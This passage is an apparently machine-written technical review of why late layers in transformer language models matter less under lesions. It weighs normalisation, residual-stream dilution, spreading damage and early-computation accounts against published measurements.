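The dilution limits a layer's influence on other layers more than its direct influence on the output. In the simple case, the final stream of a 64-layer model is the sum of 65 independent terms of equal size, so deleting the update from either layer 4 or layer 64 directly removes 1/65 of the variance. But deleting layer 4's update also removes a fifth of the variance of layer 5's input, and some of the variance of every later layer's input. Layer 64 is the last layer, so deleting its update changes no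 other layer's input. The simple case therefore predicts that direct damage is the same at every depth and that early lesions do more indirect damage.

### The Curse of Depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, gave the weakness of deep layers its name and argued that pre-norm is the root cause. They assume that the stream and the weights at every layer are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. If σ_l is the standard deviation of the stream entering layer l, they derive

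σ_l² = σ_1² · Θ(∏_{k=1}^{l−1} (1 + 1/σ_k))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". From this they conclude that the variance grows at least linearly with depth and at most exponentially.

The second step concerns J_l, the Jacobian of the layer's own computation, which shrinks roughly as 1/σ_l because normalisation divides the stream by its size. Over the whole network, a disturbance can grow by at most

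∏_l (1 + A/σ_l + B/σ_l²)

where A and B are constants. If the variance grew exponentially, this product would level off however many layers the model had. The deepest layers would be close to the identity map, which returns its input unchanged. In Llama 2 7B, the matrices I + J_l that Sun's team measured do come closer to the identity with depth.

The proof gives exponential growth only as an upper bound on the variance, although the paper's abstract states that the variance does grow exponentially. The formula cannot reach that bound, because each factor gets closer to 1 as the stream grows. With the constant factor set to 1 and a starting variance of 1, the variance grows roughly as the square of depth and reaches about 1,000 at layer 64. That is much more than the 64 of the simple case and more than enough to dilute late updates, but far less than exponential growth would give.

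Trained models also violate the assumptions. Massive activations make the stream's entries far from normally distributed, and measurements described below show that updates depend on the stream. The general trend still holds. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) describes pre-norm models of equal width with 12 to 32 layers. The variance at the last layer rose with the number of layers, and individual layers in the deeper models had less effect and were easier to swap.

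### Post-norm models

The original transformer normalised the stream after each addition, an arrangement known as post-norm:

x_{l+1} = norm(x_l + F_l(x_l))

In the simple case, the stream and the update each have a variance of 1, so their sum has a variance of 2, and normalisation brings it back to 1. Each update therefore contributes half the variance of its layer's output, whatever the depth. Each later layer halves that share, so after ten more layers the update contributes only about 0.05% of the variance. If normalisation explains the depth gradient, early layers should be weaker than late ones in post-norm models.

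Li, Yin and Liu make a similar argument about training in *Mix-LN* (2024). The error signal that adjusts the weights, called the gradient, travels backwards from the output. In a post-norm model it passes through every normalisation on the way, and each one divides it by the size of the stream, so little reaches the first layers. At the start of training, Li, Yin and Liu found tiny gradients in the early layers of a post-norm model and shrinking gradients in the late layers of a pre-norm one.

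They tested the prediction on BERT-Large, a post-norm model. Removing an early layer reduced its accuracy on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, much less than removing a late one, and removing layer 2 or 3 slightly improved it. BERT differs from Llama in many other ways, so they also trained two 12-layer models with 130 million parameters that differed only in their normalisation. They fine-tuned both models, removed single layers, and measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. In the post-norm model, removing any one of layers 0 to 7 did little harm, while layers 9 to 11 were critical. In the pre-norm model, most layers after the first could be removed individually with almost no loss of accuracy.

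This reversal is the best evidence for the account because only the normalisation changed, but it comes from very small models. Even a pre-norm model with 250 million parameters scored only 40% on ARC-Easy, where guessing gives about 25%, so accuracy had little room to fall.

BERT's early layers may also be weak partly because it was not trained to generate text in order. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) repeats the layer-skipping tests on models of protein sequences. Late layers had weak effects in all of them, but in the models that do not generate sequences in order, some early layers did too.

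### Two attempts at a repair

Li and colleagues proposed Mix-LN, which uses post-norm in the first quarter of the layers and pre-norm in the rest. The early layers then cannot inflate the stream, and the error signal passes through only a few post-norm layers. Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which keeps pre-norm everywhere but shrinks each layer's input by the square root of its position:

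x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(norm(x_l)/√l)

Sun's team trained Llama-style models of four sizes with each design. These are their perplexities, and "failed" marks values above 1,300:

| Design | 130M | 250M | 350M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | 26.95 | failed | failed | failed |
| Mix-LN | 26.07 | 21.39 | failed | failed |
| Pre-norm | 26.73 | 21.92 | 19.58 | 17.02 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 25.76 | 20.35 | 18.20 | 15.71 |

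Mix-LN helps when it trains successfully. In Li's own experiments, it lowered the perplexity of a 1-billion-parameter model from 18.65 to 18.18, but that run was shorter than the one in the table. With post-norm in half of the layers, perplexity rose to 18.86, worse than with pre-norm alone. In a brief test at 7 billion parameters, the team had to limit post-norm to two of the 32 layers (6.25%) to keep training stable.

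Models with LayerNorm Scaling trained stably at every size. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the method reduced the final loss from 2.69 to 2.50, or perplexity from 14.7 to 12.2. That model was trained on only 20 billion tokens, about three per parameter, whereas a common rule of thumb is 20 per parameter.

In the 130-million-parameter model, removing a single deep layer did more harm under both methods than under pre-norm, and LayerNorm Scaling spread the damage more evenly across the layers. LayerNorm Scaling also kept the variance at the final layer to about 25, compared with up to 175 under pre-norm.

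These results fit the account, but the mechanism is not entirely clear. In the simple case, if a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, LayerNorm Scaling makes late updates smaller relative to the stream. Layer l adds a variance of only 1/l, so the stream grows more slowly, but the updates shrink even more. At layer 64, the update is 0.125 and the stream is about 2.4, so the update is 5% of the stream instead of 12.5%. Any strengthening of the late layers must therefore come from how the weights adapt during training. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) reports that the adjustable gains in the normalisation steps learn to undo most of the fixed scaling.

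Some of the improvement also seems to have little to do with the stream's growth. Sun and colleagues tried starting training with smaller weights in some matrices, which is a common practice. They got about 70% of LayerNorm Scaling's reduction in perplexity at 130 million parameters and 60% at 250 million, even though the variance of the deep layers still grew substantially during training.

### Later tests of LayerNorm Scaling

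Sun and colleagues trained all the designs with the same learning rate at each size, which could have favoured one of them. Srivastava and Kanan tuned the learning rate separately for each design, and LayerNorm Scaling still did better than pre-norm. At 1.3 billion parameters, it averaged 50.9% on eight benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for pre-norm.

LayerNorm Scaling may not make late layers do more. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 200 and 400 billion tokens respectively, far more than Sun's team had used. LayerNorm Scaling improved the smaller model's loss slightly, from 2.18 to 2.16, but did not improve the larger model's. Contrary to the intended effect, the influential layers in both models were slightly earlier than in the ordinary pre-norm model, and predictions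 read from intermediate layers reached their best accuracy at an earlier layer.

*DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that LayerNorm Scaling did not make late layers more influential. Shiwei Liu co-authored both this study and the papers that introduced Mix-LN and LayerNorm Scaling, so the negative result does not come from a rival group.

### New kinds of residual connection

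DepthBench compares ten designs at about 400 million parameters, varying the number of layers from 16 to 70 and adjusting the width to keep the size constant. Two designs made clearly better use of depth. Hyper-Connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel streams (four in these models) that the model learns to mix. Full Attention Residuals replace the running sum with a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs, and each layer learns its own weights. The weights add up to 1, so a layer's input does not grow just because more layers come before it.

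Wang and colleagues measured how layers in the last three-quarters of the 32-layer models depend on each other. In one test, they skipped a layer and measured the relative change in a later layer's update. In the other, they swapped two layers and measured the relative change in loss. The table shows how often each effect was strong, meaning a change of more than 45% in the update or 15% in the loss.

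| Design | Strong effects of skipping | Strong effects of swapping | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | about 1% | about 8% | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Hyper-Connections | about 7% | about 35% | 2.729 | 2.699 |
| Full Attention Residuals | about 16% | about 46% | 2.751 | 2.718 |

Replacing width with depth made the pre-norm model worse and the other two better. Two variants of post-norm, DeepNorm and KEEL, were no better than pre-norm on the skipping and swapping tests, which seems to conflict with the account. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), which introduced KEEL, gives DeepNorm's formula as norm(αx_l + F_l(x_l)). A value of α above 1 gives the old stream more weight than the update, so the update may again be too small to affect later layers much.

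Hyper-Connections look more like pre-norm when single layers are removed. On ARC-Easy, the two showed a similar pattern: removing the first layer did by far the most damage, and removing most later layers did little. Full Attention Residuals depended on more of the network, especially the first and final layers. So a design can make late layers work together more closely without making each one essential, and a lesion study of a model with Hyper-Connections might still find that early damage does the most harm. This is starting to matter in practice, since DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 use related designs.

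Srivastava and Kanan challenge the assumption that a growing stream is harmful. In 16 trained models from nine families, they found that the normalisation gains before the feed-forward parts change systematically with depth, mostly increasing. Their method, LayerRoPE, replaces each layer's separate gains with one shared set, scaled and rotated by a simple function of depth. It also applies such gains to each layer's output. During training, the model learns to shrink each layer's input and enlarge its output.

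At 1.3 billion parameters, LayerRoPE's final stream variance was four times that of pre-norm and 14 times that of LayerNorm Scaling. LayerRoPE still had the lowest loss of the five designs tested and matched pre-norm's loss with an estimated 3.4 times less computation. In a separate series of narrow models, its loss kept falling almost without interruption up to 512 layers, while LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. These results undermine the idea that fixing dilution requires keeping the stream small. They do not refute the dilution argument itself, which concerns the size of an update relative to the stream, because a layer can write larger updates as the stream grows. The study does not include single-layer lesions, so LayerRoPE's effect on the damage profile is unknown.

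### What happens when a layer is skipped

Csordás and colleagues looked more closely at what the layers of existing models do, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. They first measured the size of each layer's update relative to the stream. This relative size stayed fairly constant through the first half of the layers, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few.

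Simple dilution instead predicts a curve that falls steeply over the first few layers and then flattens, from 50% at layer 4 to 16% at layer 40 and 13% at layer 60. Nothing in the derivation would produce a sudden drop halfway through.

The direction of the updates changes at the same point. For most of the first half, the updates tend to point against the existing stream, which suggests that these layers erase information. After the middle, they tend to point along it and strengthen what is already there. Independent updates, which the theory assumes, would show neither tendency, so the model seems to have learned to do something different in its second half.

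The team then skipped each layer and measured how much the update of every later layer changed:

‖(h_{l+1} − h_l) − (h̄_{l+1} − h̄_l)‖ / ‖h_{l+1} − h_l‖

Here h is the intact stream and h̄ is the stream after the skip. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later computations a great deal, and skipping one in the second half changed them much less. In another version, the layer was skipped only up to a chosen token. For most layers in the second half, this had almost no effect on the tokens that followed, so later tokens hardly depend on what those layers compute at earlier ones.

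However, late layers changed the output probabilities for the model's current prediction about as much as early layers did. The simple case predicts this combination of weak effects on other layers and full-strength direct effects on the output. But the team recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so a layer that matters for one token in a hundred can look as important as one that matters for every token.

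*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats these tests on Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. In the Llama model, later layers reused information written by intermediate layers, so the adjustments in the second half of a model are not always independent.

### Harder problems and deeper models

If a model solves a problem in stages within one pass through its layers, harder problems should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine, though they tested only 20 examples at each level.

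The architecture alone does not seem to explain why late layers change the residual stream so little. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics, later steps of a calculation used more layers. Fine-tuning Llama on such problems mostly did not have this effect. The models also used more of their layers on the answer when training did not require them to predict the question. The researchers suggest that ordinary text prediction uses up capacity on words that no amount of computation could determine.

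They also tested whether a deeper model carries out new kinds of computation by fitting a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B (28 layers) to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B (48 layers). Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so they concluded that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. This result also somewhat justifies comparing models by relative depth. But a linear map can detect only what the two models share. Anything new in the larger model would appear as prediction error, without changing which layers match best.

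In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (December 2025), Hu, Zhou and Zhang extended these tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They estimated effective depth as the layer at which one of three things happens: updates start to point along the stream, the KL divergence between the logit lens prediction and the final prediction falls to half its maximum, or the lens's top five tokens begin to overlap with the final ones by more than 30%. The table gives each estimate as a share of the model's layers, measured on school mathematics problems, first for the base model and then for a version trained to reason at length.

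| Size | Layers | Direction of updates | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 61%, 61% | 82%, 7% | 86%, 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 43%, 61% | 86%, 89% | 89%, 93% |
| 14B | 48 | 65%, 65% | 85%, 83% | 96%, 94% |
| 32B | 64 | 73%, 67% | 91%, 88% | 94%, 92% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the share stays roughly stable across model sizes, that reasoning models use no more depth than other models, and that models use no more depth on harder tasks. On competition problems, for example, the first measure gave 73% for both 32-billion-parameter models. A reasoning model can spread a hard problem over many tokens, so it may not need more depth per token.

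The claim that models waste much of their depth depends heavily on the measure. In the 32-billion-parameter base model, effective depth ends at layer 46 by one measure and at layer 59 by another. The 7% value shows how unstable a single threshold can be, a problem Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

Layers beyond the effective depth can still be necessary. In the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, updates begin to point along the residual stream somewhere between layers 17 and 20, depending on the task. Yet Nepal and colleagues found that removing layer 23 from models in this family destroys much of their ability to do arithmetic.

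### Small updates that matter

Whether a small update matters depends on its direction. Suppose the stream has a length of 100, and the choice between two tokens depends on the sign of its component along one direction, which is −2. An update of length 5 along that direction changes the component to 3 and reverses the choice. The cosine similarity between the old and new streams is still 0.999, so a pruning method based on similarity would rate the layer as almost useless.

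*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related test on questions about months, days and clock times. Rotating the stream towards a different answer in later layers consistently changed the output, while changing only its length had little effect at any depth. The weak effect of length is plausible because the final normalisation removes most differences in length before the model scores the tokens.

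For the same reason, changes in length are a poor guide to a layer's importance. *Void in Language Models* (Shemiranifar, 2025) found that the stream's length changed least in the middle layers of three models, not in the late ones. An update 12.5% as long as the stream and at right angles to it turns the stream by about seven degrees but lengthens it by only 0.8%. An update of the same size that points along the stream lengthens it by 12.5% without turning it. Late updates that mostly strengthen existing features could therefore lengthen the stream a lot and still produce only a small angular distance.

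### What normalisation leaves unexplained

The reversal in Li's matched pair of models is good evidence that normalisation helps determine which layers a model can lose. But models with the same normalisation can differ greatly. GPT-2 and Pythia both use pre-norm, yet only Pythia is highly sensitive at the end of the network, where its last layer is far from the identity map.

Pre-norm makes weak late layers likely but not inevitable, since training can also shift work to later layers without any change to the architecture. Kapl and colleagues grew models from four layers to 24 by repeatedly inserting copies of middle layers, then compared them with a model of the same final design that had all 24 layers from the start. On a reasoning task, the ordinary model's intermediate predictions reached their final accuracy by layer 18, while those of the grown models kept improving until the last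 layer. Skipping late layers also did more harm in the grown models. The better of the two growing methods matched the ordinary model's loss of 1.96 and scored 18.59% on mathematical word problems, compared with the ordinary model's 13.75%.

Dilution also does not explain the two ends of the damage curve. It makes the first layer's update large, but in the simple case the second layer's update is still 71% of the stream, so dilution cannot explain why losing the first layer is so often catastrophic when some of its neighbours are dispensable. A better explanation is that the first layers do specific work, such as combining word fragments. Dilution also does not predict that updates grow again in the last layers.

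A further test may be possible with existing data. The five models that Roll and colleagues lesioned come from three families that place normalisation differently. Llama 3.2 normalises each part's input, OLMo 2 normalises its output, and Gemma 3 normalises both. None of them rescales the running sum, so the account predicts weak late layers in each family. Mapping depth separately for each one, instead of combining them, would show whether the 70% boundary appears in all three.

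## Do models do their essential work as early as they can?

Spreading damage and weak late updates could produce much the same lesion map regardless of where a model does its most important work. Roll and colleagues speculate that lesions beyond 70% of depth caused so few symptoms for another reason, which they did not test. Models may do the most essential work as early in the forward pass as possible, leaving later layers free to refine the output. They also speculate that late layers handle something like articulation, turning the meaning and grammar that earlier layers have worked out into tokens.

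The hypothesis depends on four premises: the layers a model cannot lose are the ones that do its essential work, training favours placing that work early, the answer is largely fixed before the late layers, and the late layers only refine it.

### Being necessary and doing the work

A layer can be necessary for a calculation it doesn't perform. If the first layer acts as an extension of the embedding, as Lad and colleagues argue, losing it could ruin a calculation that takes place in layer 20.

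The damage from deleting a layer depends on the size of the missing update and on how later layers react to its absence. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) measured these separately in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*. In six training runs of Pythia-160M, they bypassed each layer except the first and last, one at a time, and compared an early checkpoint with the final one. To measure the reaction alone, they rescaled each missing update to the same size, relative to the residual stream, at both checkpoints. They measured the change in output with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL.

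| Average over the tested layers | Step 14,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top choices that changed | 29.0% | 36.9% |
| Size of the missing update, relative to the stream | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Output change for disturbances of matched size | 0.0290 | 0.0264 |

Judged by changed predictions alone, the layers became more necessary during training because their updates grew. The rest of the network reacted slightly less to a disturbance of a given size. The balance between these two effects was different in OLMo-2 7B. Tao and colleagues matched the size of disturbances between checkpoints, but not between depths. Matching them between depths would show whether early layers matter because they contribute more or because later layers react more strongly to losing them.

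The layers where removal does the most harm are not always early either. In OLMoE, removing experts did by far the most harm in the last layer. If that harm showed where the essential work happens, most of the experts' essential work in this model would happen in the last layer. *From Observation to Intervention* also reports that removing a single expert displaced the residual stream 41 times as far in the last layer as in the first. But displacement grew similarly in a Qwen model without the same concentration of damage at the end, so the size of the displacement alone does not explain why removal did the most harm in OLMoE's last layer.

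Lesions reveal what the rest of a model depends on. That may or may not be where the model does its most important computation.

### What training does with depth

Training might favour doing essential work early because every later layer can use the result. In a 32-layer model, 31 layers can use the first layer's update, but only seven can use the update from layer 24. A feature that many layers need, such as a word's part of speech, is therefore worth computing early.

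This argument is weaker for the answer itself. The training loss depends only on the final output, so a model gains nothing directly by having the answer ready at layer 10 instead of layer 30. Some work also can't happen early. A calculation that requires four look-ups in the text, each depending on the one before, needs at least four layers of attention.

Several studies have compared checkpoints to see which layers settle first. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) reports that in three Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, only the first two layers reached their final form before training ended, both in the last third of training. *Layer by Layer* (2025) also reports that Pythia's earliest layers changed little after an initial phase, while the middle layers changed most. The order may be harder to see in larger models. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery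 (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, found that nearly all layers of the larger Pythia models stabilised within the first 20% of training.

Early layers would probably settle first during training even if every layer did equally important work, because a later layer has to keep adjusting while its input is still changing. The order in which layers settle is therefore poor evidence that training moves essential work into earlier layers.

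Knowing when the depth gradient in lesion damage appears during training would be more informative. Tao and colleagues also bypassed layers in five models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, at checkpoints from about 10% of training to the end. Within each model, they ranked the layers by how many predictions changed when each was bypassed. The median correlation between rankings was 0.906 for neighbouring checkpoints and 0.675 for the first and last. Much of the ranking was therefore in place after about a tenth of training, but the study does not show when it arose. The ranking could also be stable without early layers at the top.

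The amount of damage changed more than the ranking did, mostly at a few early layers. In OLMo-2 7B, the early layers became less sensitive during training, whereas one would expect them to become more sensitive if training were concentrating essential work there.

Other measures also suggest that training moves some work deeper:

- *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) tracks neurons that respond to particular concepts. They were most concentrated in the first layer before training, and even more so at step 1,000. Later, two further concentrations formed deeper in the network, the first beginning at layer 10.
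- Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, compared each layer of Pythia-12B with the final one. Early in training, the similarity rose steadily with depth. By the end, it stayed low through the middle layers and rose mainly near the output.

The architecture also affects how soon the pattern becomes fixed. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) scores each layer's importance for recalling knowledge. Between 10,000 and 600,000 training steps, the pattern of scores across layers was almost constant in OLMoE, with an average correlation of 0.97, but much less stable in OLMo, where the average correlation was 0.54.

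Training can also leave more work for late layers without an obvious drawback, as it did in the models that Kapl and colleagues grew from four layers to 24.

The most useful missing experiment is to lesion an untrained model. The simple variance argument for pre-norm implies that early lesions will disturb more of such a network than late ones will. If early lesions already produce a higher KL than late ones at step 0, at least part of that difference doesn't come from where training puts essential work. Pythia's public checkpoints would make it fairly easy to track the difference through training.

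### When the top prediction settles

Applying the logit lens after every layer shows when the final token first takes the lead. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens, a version with a small trained correction for each layer. These are the average layers at which a token first ranked top in two 32-layer models:

| Token | Pythia 6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
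|---|---|---|
| Determiners, such as "the" | about 5 | about 5 |
| Nouns, verbs and adjectives | about 20 | about 20 |
| One-token answers to factual questions | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer factual answer | 25 | 25 |

Later tokens of a factual answer are easier to predict, so a model needs little computation to add "City" after "New York". For three-token answers in Pythia, the first token became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

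Function words may become the top prediction early partly by luck. After Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed almost 80% of these early guesses. A guess of "the" is right whenever the next word happens to be "the", even if the model has barely analyzed the sentence. However, determiners still came before content words when Gupta and colleagues recorded the last time each token became the top prediction instead of the first time, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

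*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives examples from a 12-layer model. After "Abraham", "Lincoln" was the top prediction from the first layer. In a harder case, "moon" overtook "planet" only at layer 10, and in a question about the speed of light, "second" became the top prediction only at layer 11, the last. Across 204,800 tokens, the tuned lens predicted the next token correctly 29.7% of the time after layer 8 (73% of depth) and 39.0% of the time at the end. It had therefore reached about three-quarters of its final accuracy by roughly the depth where Roll's symptoms disappeared.

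The remaining layers still changed many answers. For 12.6% of tokens, the correct prediction first ranked highest in layers 9 to 11. Adding up the figures for every layer shows that it ranked highest at some point for 46.9% of tokens. The model therefore reached the right answer and then replaced it with a wrong one for about 8% of tokens.

In many newer models, most predictions settle later still. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, recorded the layer from which the top prediction no longer changed. In five of six models, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The study used only nine prompts. The low Llama figure may also partly reflect repetition, since repeated tokens are easy to predict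 and one of that model's runs used only 45 different tokens in 2,048.

Instruction tuning also makes models settle on their predictions later. In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models, measuring the KL divergence between each layer's provisional prediction and the same model's final one. The tuned versions stayed further from their final predictions until later in the network. The gap remained, at 0.425 nats with the logit lens, when Zhou compared only tokens on which the two versions ended up similarly confident. Three of the five models in Roll's study were instruction-tuned, and those had far fewer symptoms than the base models. Late settling and resistance to lesions can evidently occur together, which fits poorly with the hypothesis.

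### Stopping before the last layer

Early exit tests more directly whether the answer is ready by an intermediate layer. The program stops there and takes the token from that layer. Wei and colleagues let the program use information it would not have in practice, which was how closely each layer's logits matched the final ones. They then looked for the similarity threshold that skipped the most computation while keeping accuracy within 5 points of the full model's.

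| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Wei's team treats these figures as upper limits, but a better exit rule could probably save more. If the program could stop processing each token exactly when its top prediction had settled, greedy output would not change. Hu estimates that this would skip, on average, layers holding 7–24% of the parameters in the five models without experts. Even then, most models would need layers well past 70% of depth to settle the choice of token.

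Wei's team found gpt-oss-20B the most suitable model for early exit, while Hu found that it settled the latest. Both could be right, because the studies use different measures. Wei's compares the scores of all the tokens in the vocabulary, while Hu's depends only on which token ranks first. The scores as a whole can be nearly final while two tokens with close scores are still trading first place.

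Early exit is also a harsher test than deleting one late layer. It removes all the remaining layers, including the last, and, like the logit lens, it can miss an answer that the unembedding matrix cannot yet decode. Poor results therefore do not prove that the essential work is unfinished at the exit layer.

Wei and colleagues note that other work has improved early exit by fine-tuning or by adding output heads. Extra heads may only read information that was already there. But if fine-tuning the model itself makes its predictions ready sooner, ordinary training had not made it do that work as early as it could.

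Tokens that settle late may matter most. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens for which the model's predicted distribution came close to its final one only in about the last 15% of the layers. In an example from gpt-oss-120B, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while the answer and the results after plus and equals signs settled late. Across eight reasoning models and settings and four difficult benchmarks, responses with more late-settling tokens tended to be more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.687. That average is less precise than it looks, because each correlation used only five groups of responses and the values ranged from −0.66 to 0.98. The correlations also do not show that late computation caused the better answers.

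Models often compute the answer early for function words, predictable names and the ends of familiar phrases, but often only later for content words, facts and the results of calculations.

### Neurons that promote, suppress and adjust

Each feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token. Lad and colleagues looked for prediction neurons, which strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and suppression neurons, which strongly lower the scores of a few.

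In 16 models from five families, prediction neurons began to appear around the middle of the network and were most common at about 85% of depth. Suppression neurons then outnumbered them in the final layers. The logit lens prediction approached the model's final prediction fastest in the layers where prediction neurons became more common. In the best-performing Phi models, almost 15% of the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons, at least three times the density in GPT-2 or Pythia.

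Lad's team trained probes on these neurons to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single suppression neurons did about as well as the model. Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model. The information was therefore spread over many neurons, which could explain why removing one late layer harms a model less than removing several. If so, the late layers do essential work that can't be detected by removing one layer at a time.

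In a separate experiment, running a block of five layers twice made the final predictions more confident when the block was in the second half of the network. Repeating layers at 80–90% of depth also improved benchmark scores. These results fit the idea that late layers sharpen a prediction, but they do not show that suppression neurons were responsible, because the experiment repeated whole layers.

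Late neurons can also regulate confidence without favouring any token. Suppose a neuron writes in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to zero. The stream gets longer, the final normalisation divides it by a larger number, and every score shrinks by the same factor. If the stream becomes 50% longer, a lead of 2 between the top two tokens shrinks to 1.33. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the top token's probability falls from 88% to 79%. The ranking stays the same, so a symptom battery that uses greedy decoding could not detect the loss of a neuron that worked only in this way.

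### What counts as refinement

Whether late layers "only refine" depends on what counts as refinement. Adjusting confidence clearly does. Gupta and colleagues also include changes like replacing "planet" with "moon", which could make the difference between a right and a wrong answer. If any late change counts as refinement, the premise can't be wrong. Under a stricter definition that includes only changes that leave the top token in place, late layers do considerably more than refine.

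Zhou's experiments are the best evidence for a division between content and manner. Zhou exchanged feed-forward parts between base and tuned models, in overlapping windows covering about 40% of the layers. The table shows how far each exchange moved the provisional predictions in the last fifth of the network away from the final prediction, averaged over five model families.

| Exchange | Early window | Middle window | Late window |
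|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned parts placed in the base model | −0.03 nats | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Base parts placed in the tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

Random disturbances of matched size in the late layers had almost no effect (+0.003 nats), so the result does not come simply from disturbing layers near the output. The effect of placing tuned parts in the base model was less robust. It fell to 0.07 nats in a check with different windows and was no longer statistically reliable.

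Zhou also had a tuned Gemma model generate text freely after replacing its late feed-forward parts with the base model's. On prompts that called for an assistant's style, judges preferred the unmodified tuned model in 94.7% of comparisons. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 51.7% to 48.3%, and accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 85.0% to 92.5%. Replacing the early parts barely changed the style score. In this model, the late feed-forward parts seem to account for much of the assistant's style but little of what tuning changed in its knowledge or reasoning.

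But the replacement parts came from a trained model, so unlike lesioned parts, they could still do whatever both versions had in common, including promoting the right token. The result also comes from only one model, which Zhou chose because its late exchanges had the largest effects. And it does not fit Qwen 2.5 7B, where losing layer 23 ruined arithmetic but not fluency.

### Where the three accounts disagree

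Early work, spreading damage and normalisation may all contribute, and weak late updates might be one reason why training places work early. But the three explanations make different predictions when taken separately.

| Test | Early work | Spreading damage | Normalisation | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm models | Early lesions still do most harm | Early lesions still do most harm if disturbances grow | Late lesions do most harm | Late lesions did most harm in small models |
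| Lesions matched for total damage | Early lesions disrupt grammar and meaning, late ones the finish | Similar errors at every depth | Similar errors at every depth | Untested between depths |
| Harder inputs | Late lesions do relatively more harm | Lesions at every depth do more harm | Late lesions matter mainly when the choice is close | Mixed, and mostly from studies without lesions |
| Larger models | A smaller share of the layers is essential | Early lesions do more harm as layers increase | More late layers are weak as layers increase, whatever the width | Mixed |

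The post-norm result is the clearest evidence for the normalisation explanation, although the reversal in Li's 12-layer models may not hold in much deeper ones. A defender of the early-work hypothesis could also reply that post-norm makes early layers hard to train, so those models did their work as early as they could. Replies like this make the hypothesis hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance how early a model can do a given task.

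*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* introduces KEEL, a design that would allow a better test of whether dilution alone causes the depth gradient. KEEL multiplies the old stream by the total number of attention and feed-forward parts, then adds an update and normalises the sum. In the simple case, a 32-layer model has 64 such parts, so every update after the first layer is 1/64 as large as the stream it joins, and all the later normalisations together shrink that update by less than 1%. The gradient should largely disappear in such a model if dilution alone causes it. If the gradient remained, spreading damage or early work would have to explain it.

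Tao's rescaling method could match early and late lesions for total damage. If the errors still differed, that would count against the simplest versions of both rival accounts. It would not prove the early-work hypothesis, because layers can specialise without the most essential work coming first.

The evidence on harder inputs looks contradictory because the studies define difficulty differently. Predictions settle in later layers for tokens that are hard to predict. Yet Csordás and colleagues found that harder mathematics problems did not use more depth, and Wei's team found that the type of task only weakly affected early exit. Most tokens in the solution to a hard problem are still easy, so an average over the whole text can hide the few that need the late layers. A lesion study could delete one late layer and compare the damage to predictions of function words with the damage to predictions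 of tokens that follow an equals sign. The tokens compared should be ones on which the intact model's top choice had a similar lead, because close choices are easier to overturn at any depth.

If models finish their essential work as early as they can, adding layers should not delay it. A task that takes 17 of 28 layers should still take about 17 in a model with 64, or 27% of its depth. Consistent with this, Wei and colleagues found that larger models were generally better suited to early exit. But the effective-depth measurements in Qwen 2.5 suggest the opposite, since updates began to strengthen the existing stream at a later relative depth in the largest base model than in the smallest. This could be because the larger model does additional work, but Csordás and colleagues concluded from two other Qwen models that the larger one spreads the same computation over more layers, which is hard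 to reconcile with finishing as early as possible.
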